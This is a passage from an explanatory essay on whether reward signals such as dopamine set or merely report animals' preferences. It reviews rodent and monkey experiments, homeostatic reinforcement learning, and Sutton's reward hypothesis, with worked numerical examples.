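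In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used the laser in a blocking experiment. Rats that already knew one cue predicted a sweet drink then saw a second cue alongside it. Normally, like Schultz's monkeys, they would learn nothing about the second cue. But when the laser made their dopamine neurons fire as the drink arrived, the rats learned to respond to the second cue.

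This shows that a dopamine burst can cause learning, but not what the rats learned. The second cue might have acquired value, as the prediction-error formula implies, or the rats might have learned that the cue came before the drink. Either would lead the rats to go to the drink.

In their 2017 experiments, Sharpe and colleagues removed the drink from this phase. When one neutral cue blocked learning about another, stimulating dopamine neurons at the start of the tone restored that learning. Suppressing the neurons as one neutral cue gave way to the next prevented rats from learning an ordinary link between the two. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for learning even when there is no reward to predict.

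But the stimulation may have made the cues rewarding. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. In one, eight rats had neurons that responded to the laser and eight control rats did not. All of them learned that a light came before a tone. On eight later trials, a clicking sound accompanied the light, and the laser fired for one second as the tone began. On eight others, a siren accompanied the light, and the laser fired two or three minutes after the tone ended. (The sounds varied from rat to rat.) Then, for four days, the tone came before sugar pellets.

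When the experimenters later played the clicks and the siren alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the food port during the clicks than during the siren, but the control rats did not. The stimulated rats had therefore learned that the clicks led to the tone. Yet they pressed a lever no more often for the clicks than for the siren, though both groups pressed more for the tone.

Eight bursts might have been too few to give value to a cue, so another experiment used simple pairs of sounds and 12 stimulated pairings, with 14 rats in each group. If each burst had acted like a reward of 1 and the learning rate had been 0.1, the first sound would have reached a value of 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, but the rats did not work to hear it.

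This experiment also used an odd feature of sensory preconditioning. Twelve pairings of neutral sounds normally produce a clear response in the final test, but 48 produce a weaker one. The usual explanation is that the animal comes to treat the second sound after the first as something different from the second sound alone. If a burst adds value, stimulated rats should respond more to the first sound. They responded less, as they should if a burst speeds up learning about the pair and so has the same effect as too many pairings.

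The remaining experiment makes it less likely that the stimulation had simply disrupted learning. Rats had to learn that one sound led to food only after a light, while another sound led to food only without the light. The laser fired at the start of either sound if the light had come before it. If this had added value to the light, it should have confused the rats, because the light predicted food before one sound and no food before the other. Instead, stimulated rats learned the task faster than controls. After 280 stimulated trials, they were still no keener than controls to press a lever for the light. With only six rats in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in value.

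Dopamine stimulation can still be rewarding. The rats in the first of these experiments later pressed a lever for the stimulation itself, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that kept pressing even when the stimulation came with a footshock. Sharpe and colleagues also cite a study in which animals would work for a cue after experimenters had paired it with stimulation many times, with no other event present. They suggest that a brief burst between two external events strengthens the link between them, whereas longer or isolated stimulation can give value to whatever is present.

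*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* favors the older interpretation, attributing the effects of stimulation to reward prediction errors. It describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures, each followed by the same juice, but one picture also came with dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys preferred that picture. This is difficult to explain if dopamine bursts only help animals learn associations, because both pictures led to the same juice. However, unlike the rats' tones, the juice was already valuable, and the stimulation might have made the monkeys treat it as better juice.

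One possible reconciliation is that dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting many features of an event, including how rewarding it is. This would explain why they also respond when an expected reward comes in a different but equally liked flavour. It would also fit the report in *The Dopamine Prediction Error* that they fire at a preconditioned cue that has never come before reward. But a burst of firing would then no longer show that the animal got more reward than it expected.

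A drug experiment gives some further evidence that dopamine is involved. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reports that rats learned less about a pair of neutral cues after receiving a drug that blocks either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors. Such a drug acts for much longer than a dopamine burst, so this result cannot show exactly when dopamine matters.

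### Mice that know where the food is

Dopamine may also affect whether an animal uses what it has learned. In 2005, Robinson and colleagues trained mice to find food in a T-shaped maze. The mice could not make dopamine, which left them so inactive that the experimenters gave some of them caffeine to get them moving. The mice did not seek the food while they lacked dopamine. After they received L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, they went to the correct side, so they must have learned earlier which side was correct.

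This is a biological version of latent learning, with dopamine in place of the food that Blodgett introduced on the seventh day. It suggests that an animal can learn where food is without dopamine, but needs dopamine to go and get it. But caffeine affects some of the same brain cells as dopamine, so it may have partly made up for the missing dopamine.

*Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine*, by contrast, reports that mice with impaired dopamine release took longer than normal mice to learn which arm of a T-maze held food. Dopamine could speed up this kind of learning without being necessary for it. But a mouse less inclined to seek food will also look like a slow learner if the experimenter measures only how often it chooses the correct arm.

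*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026, preprint) argues that dopamine has this kind of direct effect on behaviour even in normal animals. The paper reanalyses experiments in which mice smelled an odour, waited, and then received water. The mice learned to lick the spout before the water came. Researchers usually assume that licking reflects the value the mouse has learned to give the odour, and that dopamine affects licking only by changing that value.

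In one experiment, an odour predicted water equally well throughout, but some mice began to receive free water between trials. These mice licked less at the odour, and their dopamine response to it also shrank. Suppose the odour has a value of 0.8 and the mouse expects nothing beforehand. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error when the odour appears is 0.8. If free water raises the mouse's background expectation to 0.3, the error falls to 0.5 while the odour's value stays at 0.8. The mice's licking changed with the error rather than with the value.

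On the last day of training, the trial-to-trial correlation between a mouse's dopamine response to the odour and its licking averaged 0.33 across 14 mice. The dopamine response accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in licking, but by then the mice had little left to learn. Between trials, when no odour was present, licking tended to increase in the quarter of a second after a spontaneous dopamine peak.

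These are mostly correlations, and a sudden expectation of water could produce both the dopamine and the licking. The relationship between trials also disappeared in mice that received extra water signalled by another odour. When other researchers stimulated dopamine neurons during an odour that never led to water, the mice did not start licking. Hennig and colleagues can account for this with a model in which the response depends on the total error, which stays low if the odour has little value. Their conclusion that dopamine affects licking both immediately and through learning seems plausible but needs direct tests.

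If they are right, an experimenter who stimulates dopamine neurons with a laser and sees more responding cannot assume that the animal has learned anything. The solution is to test later with the laser off. The 2020 rat experiments included this test. In the task with the light and two sounds, switching the laser on or off during a final session made no difference to the rats' responses, so those rats had learned something.

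### A signal for repeating oneself

Animals tend to repeat actions as well as seek rewards. A mouse that has turned left many times after hearing a sound may turn left again whether or not it expects a reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports a separate dopamine signal that seems to produce this tendency. The signal occurs in the tail, or rear part, of the striatum, which is one of the brain's main targets for dopamine.

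Mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go left or right, depending on the tones, to get a reward. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum appeared when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It had little to do with the sound or the reward. It behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse took and how strongly that action was predicted in that situation.

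Suppose a mouse has gone left after half of the low sounds, so the prediction for going left is 0.5. When it next goes left after a low sound, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.55, and the next left turn produces an error of only 0.45. The update is the same whether or not the mouse gets a reward, so this teaching signal does not represent anything good or bad.

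The recordings matched this description. The signal shrank as nine mice learned the task. It grew again in six mice when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the noise gave no basis for predicting the turn. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal, but they did change dopamine in the ventral striatum, where the usual reward prediction error appeared.

Stimulation showed that the signal can change behaviour. When the laser triggered dopamine release on one side of the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice, they developed a bias towards the opposite side over the session. There was no bias on the stimulated trial, so the laser wasn't directly causing the choice. The mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was neither rewarding nor aversive. Stimulating the ventral striatum did bias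 mice towards a port when they could choose freely.

However, repetition alone cannot solve the task. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors started out going left and right equally often and never learned which side to choose. In the example above, going left raises the prediction for left by 0.05 and going right lowers it by 0.05, so at first the changes cancel out on average. Even if the learner drifted into a habit, it would be as likely to adopt the wrong one as the right one, because the update doesn't depend on where the reward is.

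A simulated learner with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one that also had the repetition signal learned faster. Reward first made the correct choice more common, and the repetition signal then strengthened whatever choice had become common. The mice seemed to learn the same way. Silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. Mice without the dopamine supply to the tail still learned, but more slowly and less well.

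Reward is still necessary on this account, but its role is more limited than Thorndike thought. Once reward has led the animal to favour an action, a system that does not use reward can maintain the habit. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such habits persist when the value of the outcome changes because the signal that produced them never represented that value.

### Fear without a shock

An aversive signal can also replace the event that normally causes it. In 2010, Johansen and colleagues played a tone to rats and, instead of giving a shock, used light to activate neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region important for fear. *Optogenetic dissection of amygdala functioning* reports that the rats froze more during training and in a later test. They froze considerably less than rats in earlier studies, so a real shock probably also acts through other parts of the brain.

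Researchers have since intervened closer to the source of the pain signal, in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that relays information about injury. *The lateral parabrachial nucleus is actively involved in the acquisition of fear* reports that mice learned to fear a cue when experimenters paired it with activation of the pathway from this area to the amygdala, without any shock. In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, mice received real footshocks while light silenced certain parabrachial neurons. These mice showed less fear of the cue during training and a day later.

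The signal can therefore produce some fear learning without the shock, and a shock produces less learning when part of the signal is missing. The experiments do not show whether the animals have to feel pain to learn, because activating the pathway might hurt even without an injury. People born unable to feel pain often bite their tongues or burn themselves as children, and they need other people to teach them what is dangerous. This does not settle the question either, because in many cases their nerves fail to transmit the signal, so they lack both the signal and the feeling.

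People can also learn fear from words. In a 2001 study, Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock when they saw a square of a particular colour. The volunteers sweated more when the square appeared, and their amygdalas became more active, although nobody shocked them. Monkeys can learn fear by observation. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-raised monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid after watching other monkeys react fearfully to them.

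Both cases involve aversion. The volunteers already knew that shocks were unpleasant, and the sight of a frightened monkey may be frightening. But these learners did not have to be harmed by the thing they came to fear. An instruction can attach an existing dislike to a new cue, much as a preconditioned rat connects a light to food through a tone. It is harder to see how someone who disliked nothing could learn a dislike by instruction.

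### Does dopamine also signal bad events?

Schultz's review found no two-way dopamine error for air puffs, meaning a signal that rises for good surprises and falls for bad ones. Such a signal could teach animals about both. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (2016), Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the conditions of the experiment. They recorded 72 neurons in 14 mice and used light to confirm that each one released dopamine. Many earlier studies had not confirmed this.

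When rewards were scarce, air puffs to the face reduced firing in most of the neurons, and puffs the mouse expected had less effect. An odour that predicted both water and a puff produced a response between the responses to odours that predicted only one of them. These results seem consistent with a single scale for good and bad. However, when an odour led to water 90% of the time instead of 20%, the neurons briefly fired more after a puff, which hid the decrease. Differences in the amount of reward available could therefore explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

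*Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* (Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues, 2022) reports a different pattern in rats exposed to loud white noise. The noise lowered dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and a cue that predicted the noise also came to lower it. But noise at 70 decibels lowered dopamine about as much as noise at 96 decibels, although the rats clearly preferred the quieter noise. If dopamine signaled how bad the noise was, it should have fallen more at 96 decibels. The noise also continued to lower dopamine after the rats had learned to expect it, whereas a prediction error should have shrunk.

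Other researchers have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises in response to air puffs and loud sounds, and propose that it signals errors in predicting threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw dopamine responses to threats in the same mice that showed action prediction errors, but their stimulation did not make the mice avoid anything. They suggest that different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

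Insects may use dopamine differently. In *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, Terao and Mizunami (2017) trained crickets to associate an odour with salt water, which crickets dislike. An odour that already predicted the salt water blocked learning about a new one, as reward cues do in rats. They propose that dopamine carries the prediction error in this case and that octopamine carries it for reward. Learning from prediction errors therefore seems more widespread than the use of any particular chemical to signal good or bad.

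### Behaviour without reinforcement

The behaviour analyst William Baum proposes abandoning the idea that rewards strengthen responses. In *Multiscale behavior analysis and molar behaviorism* (2018), he argues that events that have mattered for survival and reproduction over evolutionary history, such as food and injury, induce the activities connected with them. For example, food induces food-related activities in a hungry pigeon. If pecking a key has accompanied food, food comes to induce pecking too.

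Baum's best argument concerns avoidance. In one example, a man named Tom declines an invitation to his son's wedding because his ex-wife will be there. Declining brings no immediate reward, since its only effect is that he doesn't meet her. Rats will also press a lever that postpones an electric shock, although nothing happens when they press. Some theorists say that pressing reduces the rat's fear and that this relief is the reward. Baum finds an invisible fear implausible in Tom's case. He says that occasional shocks induce the rat's pressing, just as occasional encounters with his ex-wife induce Tom's avoidance.

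Baum also thinks we should study how animals divide their time over long periods. If a pigeon gets 40 pieces of food an hour from one key and 20 from another, it will tend to give the first key about two-thirds of its pecks. With this relationship, called the matching law, we can predict behaviour from how often each key provides food, without identifying which peck each piece strengthened. But Baum admits that his most general version of the law is a tautology, so it has the same weakness as a utility function that fits whatever an agent does.

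Baum's theory removes reinforcement as a process but keeps events that are good or bad for the animal, because those induce behaviour. Conditioning in his theory therefore still depends on reward and aversion. Sensory preconditioning also seems hard for it to explain, because the light and tone are paired before either is connected with food or injury. Baum could say that the tone later induces food-related activity and that the light then does too, but this describes the result without explaining how the earlier pairings had their effect. He would probably also reject the search for a signal, because he thinks only whole organisms behave, not brains.

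### What each kind of learning needs

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of learning.

| What the animal learns | What it seems to need | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral event follows another | A mismatch between prediction and event | Whether it can happen without any dopamine |
| A cue is worth seeking | A reward, or stimulation that replaces it | When a dopamine burst gives value to a cue |
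| To repeat an action in a situation | An error about the action, with reward to select a useful action first | Whether the same signal works outside the tail of the striatum |
| A cue means harm | An aversive event, a signal that replaces it, or a link to something already feared | Dopamine's role, and whether pain has to be felt |

The top row is the strongest evidence against the claim that reward and pain come first. In that row, an animal builds part of its model of the world from events that are neither good nor bad. The other rows fit the claim better, because in each of them something good or bad has to enter before the animal has a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

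Mice that cannot make dopamine could help resolve the first uncertainty. An experimenter could present two neutral stimuli, a light followed by a tone, then restore the mice's dopamine, pair the tone with food, and test their response to the light. If they went to the food when the light came on, they must have learned the link between the light and the tone without dopamine. Restoring dopamine before the test would ensure that mice that had learned the link could act on it.

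Pairing a dopamine burst with something unpleasant would help show what the burst signals. Suppose a rat knows that a light predicts a weak shock. The experimenter adds a tone, which the rat would normally learn nothing about, and stimulates dopamine neurons in the midbrain as the shock arrives. If the burst signals "better than expected", the rat should come to like the tone or treat it as a sign of safety. If the burst only marks the moment as worth learning from, the rat should come to fear the tone. Each account therefore predicts a behavior, whereas most of the evidence that bursts do not add value consists of rats failing to press a lever.

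Experiments on rats cannot show whether the feeling matters, because rats cannot report it. Researchers could instead compare human volunteers whose bodies react equally strongly to a shock but who report different amounts of pain because of a drug or distraction. If those who felt less pain learned to fear the cue just as much, the feeling would probably not be the cause of the learning.

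## Do reward signals in the brain set preferences or report them?

A reward signal sets a preference if changing the signal would change what the animal wants, and only reports one if another process has already determined what the animal wants. If dopamine and similar signals set preferences, that supports the objection that animals are driven by reward and have no internal utility function. If the signals report preferences, something else in the brain must rank outcomes, which is closer to what decision theory describes.

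### Dopamine and a measured utility function

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz began by measuring two monkeys' utility functions from choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed. Each monkey chose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with a 50% chance of either of two amounts. The experimenters adjusted the guaranteed amount until the monkey was indifferent between the two options.

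On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. If we set u(0.1) = 0 and u(1.2) = 1, then u(0.76) = 0.5. The amount the monkey likes as much as a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml then has a utility of 0.25, and the amount it likes as much as a gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml has a utility of 0.75. Repeating this step produced curves that were shallow for small amounts of juice, steeper in the middle and shallow again for large amounts. The curves also predicted how the monkeys would value 12 new gambles.

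The experimenters then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles without having to choose. In each gamble, the better outcome was 0.15 ml more than the average.

| Gamble | Average | Utility curve at this point | Response to the better outcome (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
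| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The neurons responded about twice as strongly in the middle gamble, where the extra 0.15 ml of juice added the most utility, as in the other two. The three responses should have been equal if the neurons had tracked the amount of juice. Across the whole group of neurons, the responses to the worse outcomes showed no clear relationship with utility, perhaps because the firing rate has little room to fall.

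*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reports that dopamine responses also match monkeys' preferences among different kinds of reward when the rewards are equal in size, expected value and delay.

As with Schultz's earlier recordings, the match does not show whether the signal or the preference comes first. Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a simulated prediction-error learner. Like the monkey, it came to value a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml above one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml with the same average. So the responses could have trained the monkey's preferences, but the experimenters accept that their data cannot show that dopamine neurons are the original source of the brain's utility functions.

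### When a food loses its value

Experimenters can separate the two possibilities by changing how much an animal values a reward and then checking whether its behaviour changes before it earns that reward again. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that they did not have to work for. They then made one of the two foods unpleasant to each rat by pairing it with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the other food.

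A stored value for pressing cannot explain this. Suppose training gave the lever press a value of 1. That number contains no information about which food produced it, and the rats did not press the lever while they were learning to dislike the food, so the value should still have been 1 in both groups when the lever came back. Unrewarded presses would then have lowered it equally in both. The rats must have known which food the lever produced and taken into account how they now felt about it, much as a model-based planner would. But Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing for a food they had come to dislike, so stored tendencies can also control behavior.

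Devaluation shows that rats act on goals, but the illness that changed the goal was itself aversive. In 1992, Bernard Balleine tested whether hunger alone could change a goal. He trained full rats to press a lever for a new food, then tested them hungry, with no food for pressing. Hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Apparently, the rats had to learn by eating the food that it was worth more to them when they were hungry. This supports the view that reward sets preferences, even for an animal that reasons about outcomes.

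### A cue for salt

In a different experiment, no such experience was necessary. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow. The rats learned to retreat from the lever. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

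After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond, for the first time in their lives, as if they were short of sodium. The next day, the rats saw the levers without receiving any liquid. As soon as the salt lever appeared, they approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found such salty water disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

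Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of −1. The first time it appeared without salt, the prediction error would be 0 − (−1) = +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten such trials would raise the value to −0.9¹⁰ = −0.35. More trials would bring it closer to zero but never make it positive, yet the rats went to the lever the first time they saw it again. General excitement does not explain this either, because multiplying a negative value by a larger positive number makes it more negative.

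*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the state of the body changes a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the state adds to the value instead of multiplying it, so a negative value can become positive. But adding the same amount to every lever's value would have made the third lever attractive too, so the change must have depended on what the rats remembered about each lever. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) therefore argues that the rats used a model of what the lever predicted.

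*Reward Bases* describes a simpler way to get this result, which doesn't require the learner to search through possible futures. The learner stores a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights each one by the body's current needs. Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and the sugar lever predicts 1 unit of sugar. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the salt lever's value changes from −1 to +1 and the sugar lever's value stays the same. The weights serve as a small utility function that depends on the state of the body.

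The salt experiment counts strongly against the idea that an animal wants only what has been good for it before. The rats had never learned that intense saltiness was good, so the preference was probably innate and triggered by a particular bodily state.

The contrast with Balleine's rats is puzzling. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a bodily need can act directly on a cue the animal perceives, whereas choosing an action usually depends on remembering how good its outcome was. This distinction is not absolute, because sodium-deprived rats in an older study pressed more on a lever that had produced salt, though the lever may have worked partly as a cue.

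Dopamine responses can also change before an animal has new experience of the reward. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that once rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food quickly produced less dopamine, without the cue being paired with food again. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect the animals' appetite for salt. Here dopamine looks more like a report of the need than its source, although the drug acted in only one brain region.

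### Working for the signal itself

The classic evidence that signals set preferences comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. They put electrodes in rats' brains and let them press a lever to stimulate themselves. With the electrode in certain places, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. The stimulation met no bodily need, and the rats had no reason to want it beforehand, so it seems to have created the preference. But the current excited many kinds of cells, so the experiment could not show which signal was responsible.

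Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, used light to stimulate dopamine neurons specifically. One lever gave rats one second of stimulation, and another gave them sugar pellets. Six rats received 20 pulses of light per second, which produces firing similar to a natural prediction error, and five received 50.

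When every press produced stimulation, both groups pressed. When stimulation required an average of five or ten presses, the 20-pulse group showed little interest in it but still worked for pellets, while the 50-pulse group worked hard for both.

The experimenters then played sounds that had earlier accompanied the stimulation or the pellets. In the 50-pulse group, the stimulation sound made the rats press the stimulation lever in particular, so they seem to have expected stimulation as a specific outcome, much as they expected pellets. In the 20-pulse group, the stimulation sound had no such effect, but the weaker stimulation still caused learning. In nine other rats, it restored learning about a redundant cue, and the rats learned which food that cue predicted.

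Millard and colleagues conclude that a natural dopamine burst can teach an animal without being a reward, and that self-stimulation at high rates creates an experience unlike ordinary learning. The finding about effort supports this, but their recordings of dopamine release complicate it. In three rats, a food pellet raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens more than the 20-pulse stimulation did, but not detectably more than the 50-pulse stimulation did. The stronger stimulation may therefore imitate food's effect on dopamine there more closely, even if it makes the neurons fire unnaturally fast.

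Self-stimulation also shows only that an animal can want the signal, not that the signal can set its preferences for other things, such as juice. The monkeys that came to prefer a picture accompanied by dopamine stimulation are more direct evidence that it can.

### Wanting and liking

Whether dopamine sets preferences also depends on whether "preference" means what an animal pursues or what it enjoys. Berridge studies enjoyment through facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

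*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips normally when an experimenter put sugar water in their mouths. After taste-aversion training, they gaped when given the same sugar water. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, rate milkshakes just as highly for pleasantness as other people do, even when they feel apathetic about getting them.

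Berridge calls the missing element "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure reaction. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), he keeps the quotation marks because "wanting" can also differ from a considered desire. Someone with an addiction may sincerely desire to quit but still feel pulled towards the drug.

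The rats' new dislike of sugar water shows that a reaction to taste can change with almost no dopamine. So dopamine does not set everything an animal likes or dislikes. But without it, the rats did not act on what they liked, and neither did the dopamine-deficient mice that knew where to find food. (A rat's facial reaction may not involve a feeling, so "liking" in this sense is still not quite Bentham's pleasure.)

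The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin made a similar distinction in 1997. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which we can infer from what someone chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome is when it happens.

Decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, can conflict with experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. The longer trial therefore had more decision utility, although it contained more pain. The volunteers probably relied on their memories, in which the milder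 ending counted heavily.

Berridge and Aldridge (2008) treat "wanting" as a form of decision utility. The monkeys' utility functions also measure decision utility, because the experimenters derived them entirely from choices. The match with dopamine therefore does not support Bentham's claim that agents maximise pleasure.

### Reward as a return to balance

If the value of salt depends on the body's need for it, a theory of reward should say how the brain gets from one to the other. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's current state and its set point, meaning the ideal level of variables such as temperature and glucose. They call this distance drive:

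D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a bodily variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the function. An outcome that changes the body's state from H to H′ has a reward of D(H) − D(H′).

Suppose sodium is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, so drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A salty drink supplies one unit of sodium.

| Sodium before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
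|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| 1 unit short | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| At the set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a rat that badly needs sodium and punishing to one that has enough. The reward also depends on the rat's other needs. If the rat is 3 units short of both sodium and water, and we ignore the water in the drink, its drive falls from √162 to √97. The reward is then about 2.9 instead of 5, so a thirsty rat should value the salt less.

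Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations from the set point. The discounting is essential. Suppose a rat could reduce its drive directly from 9 to 4, or first let it rise to 25 and then reduce it to 4. Without discounting, the direct route gives a reward of 5 and the detour gives −16 + 21 = 5, so the rat has no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth only −16 + 0.9 × 21 = 2.9.

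The model can also explain why animals act before a need arises. An ethanol injection lowers an animal's body temperature, but if a cue repeatedly comes before the injection, the animal learns to counteract the drop. When experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animal's temperature rose above normal. In the model, the agent learns to counteract the drop because doing so keeps its temperature closer to the set point.

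On this account, reward both reports and sets preferences. It reflects a built-in preference for some bodily states over others, and the animal learns from it to prefer whatever brings those states about. If we treat the negative of drive as the utility of a bodily state, reward is the change in utility. Stauffer and colleagues found something similar in dopamine responses to juice.

However, the model's definition of reward does not by itself explain the salt experiment. A model-free learner would compute the new, positive reward only after tasting salt in the new state. To approach the lever before tasting the salt, the rat also had to predict the salt and value it according to its current needs. It is also unclear what the set point would be for curiosity or friendship.

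### Does the brain compute a common value?

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) argued that the brain may not normally use a single scale of value to make choices. If they are right, there may be no stored utility for reward signals to set or report.

They point out that researchers infer value from choices. A neuron that seems to track value might instead track something that accompanies it, such as attention or readiness to act. People also often choose by rules that need no overall score, such as buying the cheapest product that meets their requirements. A learner can also adjust its policy directly without estimating values, as the two-logit network did.

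The dopamine recordings do not rule out a brain that never compares options by their value. Such a brain could use an estimate of expected reward as the baseline for training its policy, with dopamine carrying the errors in that estimate. The devaluation and salt results are harder to explain by trained action tendencies alone, because the rats changed their behaviour without retraining. But the rats could have avoided a disgusting food, or approached a cue for one they needed, without putting every reward on a common scale.

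The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that alter the activity of neurons that seem to code value. Many such neurons are in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated this area while monkeys chose between juices. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, as if it had raised the value of particular offers. A strong current made their choices less consistent. If the neurons' activity had merely accompanied the choice, stimulating them should not have changed it.

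This makes a common value more plausible, at least for monkeys with long practice at trading one juice against another, but it does not show that brains use one by default. In a 2017 experiment by Matthew Gardner and colleagues, rats still chose normally between foods when part of their orbitofrontal cortex was inactive, though they no longer adjusted properly to devaluation. The area may therefore matter more for predicting particular outcomes than for comparing values, or rats and monkeys may use it differently.

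If Hayden and Niv are right, that counts against realists who expect to find a utility function in the brain, but not against constructivists.

### What would settle the matter

A good test has to separate dopamine's effect on what an animal learns to value from its effect on whether the animal acts. With Balleine's procedure, experimenters can block dopamine only while a hungry rat learns how good a food is, then test its lever pressing after the drug has worn off.

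Kate Wassum and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2011, and the rats still learned that the food was worth more. In 2009, the group had prevented this learning by blocking receptors for opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, in part of the amygdala. These results suggest that rats do not rely on dopamine to learn how much a food is worth as a goal, but may rely on another reward-related signal. If so, reward signals could set preferences even if dopamine does not.

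Experimenters could test whether dopamine can set a utility function by repeating the monkey gambles with two flavours of juice that a monkey values equally. For several weeks, they would add a small dopamine burst whenever the monkey received one of the flavours. The burst would be too weak for the monkey to work for on its own. They would then stop the stimulation and measure both utility functions again, using new cues and gambles. If dopamine only reports preferences, the monkey should still value the flavours equally. If dopamine sets them, the monkey should give up more of the other juice to get the stimulated flavour, and the size of this shift should be consistent across the new gambles. A preference that appeared only with the old cues would suggest that the bursts had trained particular choices, as Hayden and Niv's account would allow, without changing a value shared across choices.

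## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A utility function can score a whole history at once, whereas a reward scores one step at a time and the learner adds up the scores. Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, says that we can still think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

The answer depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise. To do this, the designer must already know the right action in every state. The reward is much like Shah's function, which gives 1 to whatever a policy does.

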